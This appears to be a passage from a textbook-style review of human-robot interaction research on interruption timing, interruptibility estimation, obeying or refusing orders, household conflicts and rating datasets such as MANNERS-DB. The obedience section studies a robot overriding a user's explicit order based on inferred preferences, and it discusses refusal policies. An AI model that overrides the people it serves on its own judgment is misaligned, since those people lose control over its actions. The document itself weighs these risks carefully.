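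Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, measured how much a robot's questions disrupted people during a task. Thirty participants, aged 18 to 22, memorised ten words, walked to a work station and wrote the words down. The robot had to bring the right pen for the station, and on the way it asked a question such as "What station are you going to?" Each participant did one round without a question, then 15 rounds in which the question's wording, distance and timing varied. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which always brought the right pen.

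The questions did almost no measurable harm to memory. Only one of 27 comparisons with the question-free round showed a significant difference. But participants rated the robot as less helpful whenever it asked something, usually by less than a point on a five-point scale, even though each exchange lasted only about five seconds. The open question and the question asked from five metres away were each significantly more distracting than no question, but the yes-or-no questions and the question asked from closer up were not. Whether the robot asked at the start or in the middle of the walk made no significant difference.

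The round without questions always came first, so some of the drop in helpfulness could be fatigue or boredom. The participants were also working with the robot, which needed their answers to do its job. A person on a call with a client has more to lose from an interruption than someone walking across a room. Even so, a robot that has to ask should probably come close and ask a yes-or-no question.

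### How a robot estimates interruptibility

Interruptibility is how little harm it would do to interrupt a person at a given moment. *Robot Classification of Human Interruptibility and a Study of Its Effects* (Banerjee, Silva and Chernova, 2018) separates it from the decision to interrupt, which also depends on how urgent the message is. In the rule above, interruptibility affects p and c, and urgency affects b. A robot that confused the two would classify Ben as free when it had an urgent message, such as a fire warning, even if he was busy.

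They propose a scale with five values:

- **4:** the person isn't busy and knows the robot is there.
- **3:** the person isn't busy but hasn't noticed the robot.
- **2:** the person is busy, but the robot may interrupt if necessary.
- **1:** the person is very busy, and the robot should not interrupt.
- **0:** someone is there, but the robot can't tell how busy they are.

A 0 means "unknown", and a robot that gets one can move to where it sees better or try another person. The robot needs this option when Ben's door is closed.

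Some cues concern the person: where they are, which way their body and head are turned, where they are looking and where any sound is coming from. Others concern the setting, for which Banerjee and colleagues use the objects near the person. Someone in a lounge with a coffee mug looks more interruptible than someone there with a laptop. When the robot read posture and gaze unreliably, reliable object recognition improved its estimates. The office software of 1999 also used calendars, deadlines, keyboard activity and the sound in the room, and a household robot could use some of these if the family agreed.

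Every cue can mislead. A person looking at the robot may be free, or may have looked up because it just drove into their meeting. Banerjee and colleagues note that engagement with a robot differs from interruptibility, since someone resting on a sofa may be interruptible while paying the robot no attention. Phone use is an even less reliable cue. Half of the participants in their user study used their phones during breaks, so in that room a phone was often a sign of free time. When Ben is in his study, a phone is the main sign that he is busy. A robot that learned what phone use means in one of these rooms would misinterpret it in the other.

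### The 2018 robot and its user study

*Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (Banerjee, Silva and colleagues, 2018) presents its robot as the first mobile robot to estimate interruptibility using only its own sensors. Separate programs detected people, faces, joints and objects in the camera image, and a statistical model used the sequence of detections to classify the person as interruptible or not. The robot approached after the model had classified the person as interruptible for 2.5 seconds without a break.

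An earlier version had been almost perfect on recordings from a controlled kitchen. In pilot runs for the new study, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was only 0.79, and its answer often changed even when the scene barely did. Adding information about joints raised the score to 0.87. But the researchers trained the final model on data from the same room and the same tasks, so this score is weak evidence of how well it would do in a home.

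Participants in the study built wooden structures in a mock factory, and the experimenters staged breaks by pretending that equipment had failed. The robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own structures and left if a participant didn't respond within two minutes. The analysis covered 42 people aged 21 to 29, with 14 in each of three groups. The robot interrupted at random times in the first group and used the model to choose when to interrupt in the second. In the third, a hidden person watched the robot's camera feed and chose when it should interrupt.

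| Result | Random | Model | Hidden person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait before approaching someone who was building | 17 seconds | 46 seconds | 176 seconds |
| Average wait before approaching someone on a break | 19 seconds | 10 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Share of interruptions that came during building | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Median number of requests a participant ignored | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Median delay before a participant in mid-build started helping | 48 seconds | 21 seconds | 12 seconds |
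| Median rating for timing and consideration, out of 10 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Participants clearly preferred the better-timed robots, but all three groups completed about the same total number of tasks, as the researchers had predicted from earlier work on manual tasks. People could ignore the robot until they reached a convenient stopping point, and many did. Ben can't pause his client in the same way, so this result doesn't show that interrupting calls is harmless.

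The model also helped the robot less than the paper's summary suggests. Compared with random timing, it did not significantly change how many requests people ignored, and its effect on how long they took to help fell just short of significance. Most of the improvement in the robot's efficiency came from the group in which a person chose when the robot should interrupt. Almost a third of the model's interruptions came in the middle of a build.

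Two people with the same training and instructions took turns as the hidden operator, and they disagreed about when to interrupt. One never interrupted a build. The other liked to go in as the participant was finishing and sometimes arrived too early. If two trained observers watching the same room can't agree on a good moment, there may be no single correct answer for a robot to learn.

### Newer studies of when robots should step in

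People don't always prefer the robot that intrudes less. In *When Should Robots Intervene* (2026), Hriscu, Bo and colleagues had 32 people, none of whom worked in a hospital, play a nurse preparing a tray for a patient. Each participant did this twice, with a different version of a robot each time. One version followed the participant, offered help whenever they moved or turned, and asked them to look at it while they talked. The other kept its distance and offered help only at certain moments, such as when a participant turned to face it or reached a difficult part of the task.

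Participants rated the constant version as more intrusive than the selective one, at 2.88 out of 5 against 1.91. The researchers expected them to prefer the selective version, but only 15 did, while 14 preferred the constant version and 3 had no preference. Ratings of the robot's intelligence and of how engaged people felt barely differed between the two. Some participants liked the constant version's company in an unfamiliar place, and some felt isolated with the selective one.

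The two versions spoke almost equally often, about 28 times per session for the constant one and 26 for the selective one. So the difference in intrusiveness probably came from when the robot spoke, what it said and how close it stood. The study can't separate the effects of these three factors because the versions differed in all of them. Someone working in their own kitchen may also want much less company than someone pretending to be a nurse for the first time.

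What people have to do when interrupted also matters. In *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (2026), Xu, Cagiltay and colleagues invited 20 families to a laboratory with a living room and a playroom, and split each family between the two rooms. Experimenters secretly controlled a robot that connected the rooms by video call for ten families, and recorded and shared 30-second clips for the other ten. Every family tried a reactive version, which waited for someone to ask, and a proactive one, which started calls or recordings itself at set times.

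In interviews afterwards, five of the ten video-call families described the proactive robot as disruptive. None of the families with recorded clips did, and seven of them liked that it caught moments they would have missed. Eleven of the 20 families liked that the reactive version let them control the timing. These counts include only what families happened to bring up, so they don't show how many would have agreed if asked. The pattern makes sense, though, because a call needs an immediate answer and a clip can wait. Similarly, Ben can read a message after his call, whereas a question at the door interrupts him during it.

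Xuan and colleagues tried to learn people's preferences about timing, tone and control from simulated users. They had a language model play 1,000 people through a week of activities, and trained a small assistant, meant to run on a phone, on about 100,000 of their reactions. They measured how often the assistant's choice between speaking and staying silent matched what a simulated user wanted. The untrained assistant matched 14% of the time. Training raised this to 82%, and adapting to each simulated user raised it to 88%.

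The match fell to 55% or 40% when a different language model played the users, so an assistant trained this way has partly learned patterns specific to one simulator. The researchers treat the simulation as a check on the method and don't claim that it predicts how real people will react. When 34 real people compared pairs of responses in illustrated everyday scenes, they preferred the personalised response 62% of the time, which is better than chance but far from the figures in simulation. In a second part of the study, the same people on average rated an assistant that adapted to their feedback higher for trust and comfort than a fixed one, though the groups were too small for a proper test.

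### Someone can be free and still not want to hear it

Drawing on studies of phone notifications, Xuan and colleagues add that whether someone welcomes a message depends on what it says, who it comes from and how the person has dealt with similar messages before, as well as on what they are doing. Ben, for example, may be free all afternoon and still not want to hear about a discount on robot accessories.

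The rule can take this into account through b. If there is only a 50% chance that Ben cares about a message that would otherwise be worth 1 point, then b is 0.5 and the threshold drops from 20% to 10%. b can also depend on where the message comes from, because Ana is waiting for an answer if she asked a question, but there may be nobody waiting if the robot came up with a suggestion itself.

*MemoProAgent* (2026) shows how much the usefulness of an interruption depends on its content. It tests assistants for AI glasses that watch what the wearer is doing, remember their past and decide when to speak, for example to remind the wearer to buy something that has run out. None of the models scored above 15%. When the researchers gave one of them, GPT-5.3-Chat, the right memory at the right moment, it scored 96%. It scored 38% with the right memory but no help on timing, and 15% without the memory.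 Solving the timing problem alone would therefore still leave this assistant with a low score.

A robot needs to be more careful when it relies on habit. If Ben has answered every question about tea for a month, the robot can reasonably expect him to answer the next one. But if Brian Marquis has ignored his last five reminders to take medication, a robot that learned only from habit would conclude that he doesn't want them and stop. The robot should use his habits to decide when and how to remind him, but not whether to remind him at all.

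### How a bad policy shows itself

The most obvious sign that a robot interrupts too much is that people stop responding. In the 2018 factory study, participants who got badly timed requests ignored more of them than those whose robot had a person choosing when to ask. A few skipped one of their own builds, or started the robot's task and left it unfinished. Ignored requests are easy to count, and the number should rise well before anyone complains.

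Xuan and colleagues note that repeated bad experiences lead users to ignore or disable an assistant's suggestions. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011), which describes software for monitoring teams in the field, expects users under stress to quickly discard an aid that gives alerts every second. It also warns that people working at speed may overlook alerts and fail to see what they mean for the plan. So a robot that constantly talks about tea can make people less likely to notice or act on its fire warning, even if nobody has switched it off.

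A robot that interrupts too little leaves much less evidence than one that interrupts too much, because people can't ignore a warning it never gave and rarely complain about its silence until something goes wrong. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for service robots with 1,507 recorded or generated sessions, therefore scores missed and unwanted interruptions separately. In one session, a child climbs a shelf while the adult nearby faces the other way, and the robot should warn the adult without waiting for a request. In others, people are reading, using a phone or chatting with a friend, and the robot should leave them alone. The benchmark also checks whether the robot gives up politely after someone turns down its offer.

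A single combined score could hide the fact that a robot never speaks, since such a robot would do well in every scene where people are reading. It would also never have to handle a refusal, because it would never make an offer. Feng and colleagues tested five commercial-style services that process live sound and video, and none performed consistently well across complex interactions.

A household that adjusts its robot only in response to complaints will tend to make it too quiet. One remedy is for the robot to record the remarks it held back and go through a few of them with Ben at the end of the day, when asking him disturbs him very little. He can then say which ones he would have wanted to hear.

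## Deciding whether to obey, adapt, delay or refuse

Ana has a neighbour round for coffee when she tells the robot, "Read out my messages." Normally the robot should do it, but one of today's messages may be from her doctor, and the neighbour would hear it. Ana may have forgotten about that message, or she may not mind. The robot can respond in five ways.

| Response | What the robot does | When it makes sense |
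|---|---|---|
| Obey | Reads the messages aloud | Ana almost certainly means it, or a mistake would do little harm |
| Adapt | Shows the messages on a screen that only Ana can see | Another method serves the same purpose with less risk |
| Delay | Tells Ana that it will read them later | Nothing is urgent, and the doubt will soon pass |
| Ask | "Aloud, or on the screen?" | Ana can answer easily, and her answer would settle the matter |
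| Refuse | Says that it won't read them, and why | The harm would be serious, and Ana can't make it acceptable by agreeing to it |

The choice depends largely on which mistakes the robot could put right afterwards. It can't undo reading out a diagnosis in front of the neighbour, whereas hearing a message half an hour late usually does Ana no harm. Waiting also leaves the other four responses open. But if the school has written to say that a child is ill and needs collecting, waiting for the neighbour to leave is harmful too.

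It also matters who would be harmed. Ana can accept the risk of embarrassing herself, but if the message is from Ben's sister and concerns his debts, the robot has a stronger reason to keep quiet, even if Ana insists.

Adapting an order works only if the robot has understood the order's purpose. If Ana asked to hear her messages because her eyesight is poor, showing them on the screen won't help her. The robot should therefore tell her what it has changed, so that she can change it back. Asking her first can also reveal what she might have wanted to hide, as "Shall I read out the one from the clinic?" would. The robot can avoid this by asking "Aloud, or on the screen?"

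### Five conditions for accepting an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list what has to hold before a robot should accept an order:

1. **Knowledge:** the robot knows how to do it.
2. **Capacity:** the robot is physically able to do it.
3. **Goal priority and timing:** the robot can do it right now.
4. **Social role and obligation:** the robot's role obliges it to do this for this person.
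5. **Normative permissibility:** doing it breaks no norm or principle.

Ana's order passes the first three conditions if the robot can read, its speaker works and it isn't busy. It passes the fourth because the messages are hers, and the same order from the neighbour would fail it. The doubt about the doctor's message falls under the fifth.

Briggs and Scheutz built these checks into a small humanoid robot. A supervisor can oblige it to do most things, but some goals are reserved for an administrator. Whoever gives the order, the robot may decline anything that could harm a person or itself. In a demonstration, a person told it to walk forward while it was standing at the edge of a surface. Its sonar detected nothing ahead to stand on, so it refused and gave that reason. The person repeated the order, and the robot answered that it was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and repeated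 the order, and the robot walked forward.

Because the robot gave a specific reason, the person knew what would change its answer. If it had said that it didn't know how to walk, a promise to catch it would have been irrelevant. In Ana's case, telling the robot "She drove me to the clinic" would address its objection, as the promise did.

The robot did not verify that promise, though, so a person who was lying could have made it walk off the edge. The checks also only allow the robot to accept or reject an order, not adapt it. Under the safety principle, any possible harm is grounds for refusal, however unlikely, so a robot that applied it strictly might never carry a cup of hot tea. Briggs and Scheutz presented the system as a proof of concept and had not yet tested it systematically with people.

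In a later review, *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues treat when to reject an order and how to word the rejection as separate problems. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) provides some evidence on the wording. In that study, 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, rated a robot's responses to ten risky requests, such as lifting a crate loaded above the robot's rated capacity. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused and voiced concern about people getting hurt, and 6.20 when it refused and offered something safer, such as fetching a dolly. But every request was clearly dangerous, which Ana's order probably isn't, and people may be much less forgiving of a robot that refuses a reasonable request.

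### When a robot gains by departing from orders

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, work out mathematically when a robot serves a person better by not doing as they say. In their model, the person knows what they want and gives an order at each step. The robot doesn't know what they want and has to infer it from the orders so far. People make mistakes, but good orders are more likely than bad ones. The probability of ordering action *a* is proportional to

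exp(Q(a) / β)

where Q(a) is how much the action is really worth to the person and β measures how error-prone they are. If β is close to 0, the person nearly always gives the best order. If β is very large, their orders are almost random.

Suppose Ana has asked for her messages 20 times while she had a visitor, 18 times on the screen and twice read aloud. The odds are 9 to 1, so under this model the screen is worth β × ln 9, or about 2.2β, more to her than reading aloud. The robot treats the two requests for reading aloud as mistakes. The next time she has a visitor, it will use the screen even if she asks it to read aloud.

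If that conclusion is right and the better option is worth 1 point more, a robot that obeyed every order would lose 2 points over 20 such visits, while one that always used the screen would lose nothing. Milli and colleagues call the second robot's average gain over plain obedience the autonomy advantage, which here is 0.1 points per order.

"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model and perfect reasoning never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one. If the person always gives the best order, the best robot always obeys. The more mistakes a person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by departing from their orders, but the longer it takes to learn what they want, because their orders are poorer evidence.

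Now suppose that the visitor on those two occasions was Ana's sister, from whom she has no secrets. The robot's model records whether there is a visitor but not who it is. In this case Ana made no mistakes, and a robot that always used the screen would overrule her exactly when she had a good reason for asking. Over 20 such visits, an obedient robot would lose no points and one that always used the screen would lose 2, so the advantage of always using the screen is now −0.1 points per visit. The same 20 orders are consistent with both cases, and the robot is equally confident in each.

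Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features. Robots whose models lacked some of the features obeyed less than they should have, and some would have performed better by obeying blindly. Adding extra, irrelevant features to the model made robots obey more than they would have with the true model, but they still performed better than blindly obedient robots. A designer who isn't sure whether the visitor's identity matters should therefore include it in the robot's model.

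A wrong guess about how error-prone Ana is does less damage. It changes the size of the 2.2β but not which option ranks first, at least if the robot chooses preferences only by how well they fit her orders. If it also uses prior beliefs about what she wants, getting β wrong can change what it does.

A robot can sometimes detect that its model is missing something. In the simulations, it obeyed all of the first ten orders and checked whether each would have been the best choice under any preferences its model allowed. Suppose the model's only feature is volume, and Ana picks medium when she could have had loud or quiet. Loud would be best if she liked noise, and quiet if she disliked it. No preference about volume alone makes medium the single best choice, so something else must matter to her. A robot that sees many such orders should go on obeying. This check improved the results of robots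 whose models lacked features and did not worsen the results of the others.

But it wouldn't catch the problem with Ana's sister. With only two options, some preference justifies either order, so the robot would pass its own test and keep overruling her.

A later paper, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), questions this model of the person because it treats people's errors as random, when they are often systematic. For example, the way a choice is framed can change a person's answer. If Ana tends to accept whatever the robot offers first, the robot will wrongly infer that she prefers it. The model also assumes that her preferences stay fixed, but they may change.

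The analysis also leaves out how disobedience affects the relationship, since each step is independent of the next. In Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulations, a refusal changes how much the person trusts the robot afterwards. If the robot overrules Ana twice in front of her sister, she may stop asking it to read anything.

In the long run, Milli and colleagues favour robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but they want robots to err on the side of obedience until the robots' models improve. That is sensible advice for a household robot that knows little about who is visiting and why, as long as it can also ask questions.

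### Why a suspicious order should usually lead to a question

Suppose Ana gives the robot 100 orders, and 5 are mistakes that she would take back if she noticed the problem. The robot flags 4 of the 5 mistakes as suspicious, along with 10 of the 95 good orders. That is a fairly capable detector, but only 4 of its 14 flags (29%) are correct. If the robot refuses every order it flags, it stops 4 mistakes but also refuses 10 good orders.

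To compare the policies, suppose the robot loses 10 points for carrying out a mistaken order, 3 for refusing a good one and 1 for asking a question. Suppose also that Ana always answers correctly.

| What the robot does with flagged orders | Good orders refused | Mistakes carried out | Questions asked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys anyway | 0 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Refuses | 10 | 1 | 0 | 40 |
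| Asks | 0 | 1 | 14 | 24 |

One mistake remains because the robot never flagged it. Asking works best because Ana can tell the 4 mistakes from the 10 good orders, which the robot can't do by itself.

These results depend on the penalty for a mistake. If it is only 2 points, as for bringing the wrong biscuits with the coffee, the total penalty is 10 for obeying, 16 for asking and 32 for refusing, so the robot should obey without asking. The results also depend on Ana's answers. With the original penalty, if she absent-mindedly says yes to 2 of the 4 mistakes, the total for asking rises from 24 to 44, which is worse than refusing. When a mistake could be fatal, such as a second dose of a strong medicine, one careless yes outweighs any number of needless refusals, so the robot should wait until someone else has checked. It should also wait if the person giving the order has dementia and can't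 reliably confirm it.

The same detector is less useful for a careful user. If Ana made 1 mistake in 100 orders instead of 5, the robot would still flag about 10 good orders, and only 7% of its flags would be correct. The robot should then require stronger evidence of a mistake before it speaks up, just as it needs better odds before disturbing Ben over something minor.

Kuzmenko and Shvai used a simulation to test the value of asking. A robot received a series of orders, some of them risky, and had only a noisy estimate of the risk. It learned by trial and error to choose among complying, four styles of refusal, asking for clarification and proposing an alternative. With all these options, it complied with risky orders and caused harm in 1.7% of cases. When the researchers removed clarification and alternatives, that figure rose to 5.0%, and the robot's F1 score for refusing the right orders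 fell from 0.81 to 0.46.

Part of the large drop in F1 comes from the simulation's design. Every request for clarification halved the noise in the robot's risk estimate, whereas a real person may be distracted or give a vague answer. The robot also earned a small bonus whenever it proposed an alternative. The result shows that a robot can make good use of questions if the answers are informative, but studies in real homes are needed to find out how often they are.

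### Whether the user's wish should prevail

Asking Ana settles the matter if her answer should decide it. One view is that in her own home it always should, because she has to live with the result and knows things about her life that the robot doesn't. *Machine ethics in care* discusses a strong version of this view, in which a care robot acts as its user's "moral avatar" to enhance the user's autonomy. Roughly, the robot would act on the user's moral outlook instead of one its manufacturer chose.

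Well-meant help can also harm the person who gets it. Drawing on psychological research, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati note in *Should I Help?* that accepting help can make a person look incompetent to others, undermine their sense of achievement and deprive them of practice. They suggest that a robot should offer help only if its usefulness outweighs harms like these.

Suppose Ana says that she will pack her own bag, which would take her ten minutes alone or five with the robot's help. If her taxi comes in twenty minutes, she can pack in time alone and may not care about saving five minutes. If it comes in seven, she needs help to catch it, so the robot has good reason to offer again. If it comes in three, they could not finish in time even together. She can still turn down any offer.

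Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating anyone's preferences as the final standard, because preferences change over time and across contexts, and some result from pressure or addiction. They argue that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. A general-purpose assistant would follow the norms of a good assistant, which helps a person make an informed choice without presuming to know what they want or choosing for them. It also respects other people, so it may try to talk someone out of acting in anger and may refuse to directly harm a third party.

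When a competent adult takes a risk with their own health, the two views differ less than they seem to. *Shared Control in Human Robot Teaming* (Matsumoto and Riek, 2022) gives the example of a person who wants less help from a robot with washing, although they won't get as clean and their health may suffer. The robot could override the person, comply, or explain the trade-off. It could also start with the safer method and comply if the person insists.

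If the robot puts the user's wish first, it complies. If it follows the norms of a good assistant, it explains the risk once and then complies, because those norms include respect for autonomy. Starting with the safer method is harder to defend on either view, because the user has to object to get what they asked for, and someone who depends on the robot to get washed may not feel able to. Overriding the user would be paternalistic, and Matsumoto and Riek warn that frustrated users may stop using the robot altogether.

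Views differ more sharply when a person's wishes conflict with each other. In January, Ana tells the robot not to bring her whisky, whatever she says later. In March, she orders a glass. A rule that the robot must follow her stated wish doesn't settle which of the two counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, which supports following the January instruction, but they also want an assistant to let those values change. The robot could remind her of what she said and ask whether she has changed her mind. If she calmly says she has, the robot would be acting as her guardian if it refused again.

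### Settling the conflict in advance

Some conflicts are too serious to work out on the spot. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) consider a care robot whose user refuses medication, so that respecting the user's autonomy conflicts with preventing harm to them. People such as doctors, nurses, carers and patients decide beforehand which principle should take priority in which circumstances, and the robot carries out their decision. The "interaction" in the title refers to this process rather than to a conversation between the robot and the user, which Townsend and colleagues leave to other research.

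They ask those people to choose as if they didn't know whether they would end up as the patient, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. A diagram called a decision ladder then breaks the decision into steps, from the reminder that a dose is due to the robot's final action. In the example, this leads to four rules:

- If the medication is critical and urgent, give it and call for support immediately.
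- If it is critical but less urgent, the robot has two hours.
- If it isn't critical, accept the refusal and keep count.
- After ten refusals in a row, call for support and reset the count.

The rules make sensible use of delay. Missing a vitamin tablet does little harm, so the robot can accept the refusal and still detect a pattern of refusals that someone should look into. But Townsend and colleagues wrote the rules as an illustration and leave consulting doctors, carers and patients to future work.

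The first rule would be hard to accept when the user is a competent adult, because it has the robot give critical medication to someone who has refused it. None of the four rules depends on whether that person understands the decision. In England, a competent adult can lawfully refuse even life-saving treatment. A robot that called for support and left the medicine within reach would respect that right and still bring help quickly. The case for overriding a refusal is stronger if the user is confused, so the rules need to distinguish confused users from competent ones.

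The second rule also differs between its plain-English and formal versions. In plain English, the robot must wait two hours before giving a critical medicine of moderate or low urgency. The formal version lets it give the medicine at any time within two hours, but only if the urgency is low. A robot following the formal version would have to give a medicine of moderate urgency within a minute instead of waiting two hours.

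### When two residents disagree

Ana has fallen twice, and she tells the robot to film in the living room so that her doctor can see how she walks. Ben tells it not to film him. Letting the user's wish prevail doesn't resolve the conflict, since both are users in their own home. The role condition from Briggs and Scheutz doesn't resolve it either, because in their system an obligation to any one person is enough. If Ana and Ben are both supervisors, the robot is obliged both to film and not to film.

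The robot could add up what each option is worth to everyone. If filming is worth +6 to Ana and −4 to Ben, the total is +2 and the robot films. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace the usual argument for this method to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If everyone's preferences, including the robot's, obey the standard axioms of rational choice, and the robot agrees with the household whenever its members are unanimous, then the robot's score for each option must be a weighted sum of theirs. But the theorem doesn't supply a common scale for comparing Ana's +6 with Ben's −4. Ben could also stop the filming by reporting −40 instead of −4 once he knows how the robot decides.

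Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss other ways to combine people's judgments, such as giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. That would protect Ben from the camera, but it would also let him stop Ana from ever playing the radio. They also suggest giving a veto to people whose particular rights are at stake, such as copyright holders. This seems more workable for a household, because Ben could have a veto over film of himself without having one over the radio.

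The robot can still adapt an instruction that someone has vetoed. Filming only when Ben is out might be worth +4 to Ana and 0 to Ben. That is 4 points, compared with 2 for filming all the time, and Ben has no reason to veto it. The robot should look for an option like this before choosing between Ana and Ben.

Role norms can settle such cases only after people have agreed on them. Ana and Ben could do this when the robot arrives by listing the decisions that need both of them, much as Briggs and Scheutz reserve some goals for an administrator. The list would include filming in shared rooms and letting visitors in while one of them is away. Until they have agreed, the robot should leave the camera off when Ben is in the room, because it can start filming later but can't take back footage the doctor has already watched.

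## Learning what is appropriate from many people's ratings

A robot that has just arrived in Ana and Ben's house knows nothing about either of them, but it doesn't have to start from nothing. Researchers have asked hundreds of people to judge what a robot should do in pictures of homes and offices. A model trained on their answers can give the robot a rough idea of good manners before it meets the family. The procedure is simple:

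1. Generate many scenes in which the number, position and activity of the people vary.
2. Ask several people to score each action the robot could take in each scene, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).
3. Train a model to predict the scores from a picture or description of the scene.

*Mind Your Manners!* (Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes, 2022) introduced MANNERS-DB, a dataset of people's ratings of how appropriate a robot's actions are in a living room. A game engine drew the same room many times, randomly varying the number of adults, children and animals, their positions, the directions they faced and whether music was playing. About 15 people per scene, recruited online, then scored actions such as vacuuming, carrying food and starting a conversation. They also explained their scores in their own words and said whether the picture contained an animal or a child, which helped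 to identify raters who weren't paying attention.

The models in that study received 29 numbers for each scene, not the pictures themselves. The numbers included the distance to the nearest person and whether that person faced the robot, but they contained very little about what people were doing. They recorded how many people were on the sofa and whether music was playing, but not whether anyone was on the phone, so a model trained on them can't take Ben's calls into account.

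### How many scenes and ratings there are

Published scene counts for MANNERS-DB differ, mostly because some include every scene generated and others only the scenes used. Tjomsland and colleagues generated 1,000 scenes but used only 750, with 650 for training and tuning their models and 100 for testing them. *Federated Learning of Socially Appropriate Agent Behaviours in Simulated Home Environments* (Checker, Churamani and Gunes, 2024) gives the total as about 1,000, while *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) gives it as 750.

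The reported number of ratings is either 9,584, for the 650 training scenes, or 11,050, for all 750 scenes. Both work out at about 14.7 ratings per scene. Each rating is one person's full set of scores for one scene.

Some scenes have a circle showing the area where the robot will work, and others have an arrow showing where it will go. Raters scored eight actions in each kind of scene, which makes 16 if the two sets are counted separately. Seven actions are in both sets, so there are nine different actions.

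MannersDB+ extends the dataset to three robots. Its scores come from 9,238 ratings, a figure Doğan and colleagues mistakenly describe as the number of human annotators. *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) reports 444 annotators, who rated about 21 scenes each. OfficeDB adds five office spaces, and *Mind the Context* (Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) combines it with MannersDB+.

| | MANNERS-DB | MannersDB+ | OfficeDB |
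|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Living room | Living room | Two large offices, a small office, a meeting room and a hallway |
| Robots | Pepper | Pepper, Nao and PR2 | Pepper, Nao and PR2 |
| Scenes | 1,000 generated, 750 used | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Raters per scene | About 15 | About 3 | About 3 |
| Actions scored per scene | 8 | 9 | 9 |

### What moves the scores

In MANNERS-DB, distance and direction affect the ratings most. Most actions score higher the further the robot is from people, especially vacuuming, mopping and carrying big objects such as tables. The exception is starting a conversation, which scores higher close up and highest when the robot and the nearest person face each other. For the other actions, raters preferred the robot and the person to face away from each other. The number of people in the room hardly affects the scores, except for vacuuming and mopping.

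A small neural network learned these patterns well. Its predictions differed from the raters' average score by 0.46 points on the five-point scale. (This and the other errors below are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large mistakes.)

A language model can guess people's ratings fairly well without being trained on them. Zhang and Soh (2023), in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, gave written descriptions of the MANNERS-DB test scenes to a version of GPT-3.5. Its error was 0.74, slightly lower than the 0.76 they measured for one of the models by Tjomsland and colleagues, which had learned the actions one at a time. But it was poor at judging space. Zhang and Soh picked out 56 cases in which it had rated vacuuming or mopping as appropriate even though the robot would clearly invade someone's personal space. When they asked it directly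 whether the robot's working area intruded on anyone, it was wrong every time. Language models have improved a lot since then, so current ones may not make this mistake.

### What averaging hides

Suppose ten people rate whether a robot should start a conversation with someone who is reading on the sofa. Five like company and give it a 5, and the other five want quiet and give it a 1. The mean is 3, or "neutral" on the scale, although none of the ten is neutral. A robot that acts on the mean might make one brief remark and leave, which would disturb the people who wanted quiet and disappoint those who wanted company.

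The usual measure of accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because a model that predicts 3 has an error of 0 against the average even though it is off by 2 for each of the ten people. The average would also be 3 if all ten had given a 3, and in that case a brief remark might be exactly right.

The raters disagreed a lot. Zhang and Soh counted a score of 3 or more as "acceptable" and found that the average rater agreed with the majority 73.6% of the time. A robot that always followed the majority would therefore go against about a quarter of individual judgments.

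Tjomsland and colleagues measured how much of the variation in individual scores comes from differences between scenes. It was about 30% for vacuuming but only 11% for starting a conversation, where the rest came from differences between raters and from people's inconsistency. The figure for carrying drinks was only 4% to 5%, which doesn't necessarily mean that people disagreed more about drinks. If carrying drinks is fine almost everywhere, changing the scene can't change the score much.

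Averaging many people's ratings makes differences between scenes easier to detect. For ratings of how appropriate it is to start a conversation, averaging raised reliability from 0.11 for a single rater to 0.60, where 1 is perfect. If people agree to the same extent in the newer datasets, an average of three raters would reach only about 0.27. Three answers are also too few to distinguish a real split in opinion from one person clicking the wrong box.

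A model can learn to predict how much people's opinions vary as well as the average opinion. To test this, Tjomsland and colleagues set the answers for seven of the eight actions to 1 in half of the data and to 5 in the other half. In the example they show, the model's predicted uncertainty was high for those seven actions and low for the eighth, which they had left unchanged. A robot with such a model could learn that people are split about talking to someone who is reading. That split would be a good reason to ask Ben, but the robot couldn't infer his preference from it.

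Other researchers remove much of the disagreement before training or testing a model. In *RobotEQ*, Fang, Lian and colleagues (2026) had at least three people judge whether each action was proper in the scene shown in a picture, and used the majority's answer as the label. If agreement was low, experts could discard the action. The researchers had also chosen raters partly by how well their trial answers matched majority-vote labels, so some of the high agreement they report results from this selection. However, they also score models by how often the models agree with a randomly chosen rater, which preserves some of the remaining disagreement.

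### Asking people for their reasons

Reasons can help to explain a split. One person may not want a robot to carry hot food through a crowd because someone could get burned, while another cares more that the guests get fed. GRACE, the system by Doğan and colleagues, uses such explanations in three steps:

1. It predicts whether people would agree about the scene.
2. If they would, it uses a language model's scores without changing them.
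3. If they wouldn't, it combines those scores with a person's explanation to produce corrected scores.

In the third step, the researchers sorted the written explanations in MannersDB+ into seven categories, such as safety, crowding and how close the robot was. On safety, for example, an explanation counts as "safe", "dangerous" or neutral. A neural network learns how each label should change the scores.

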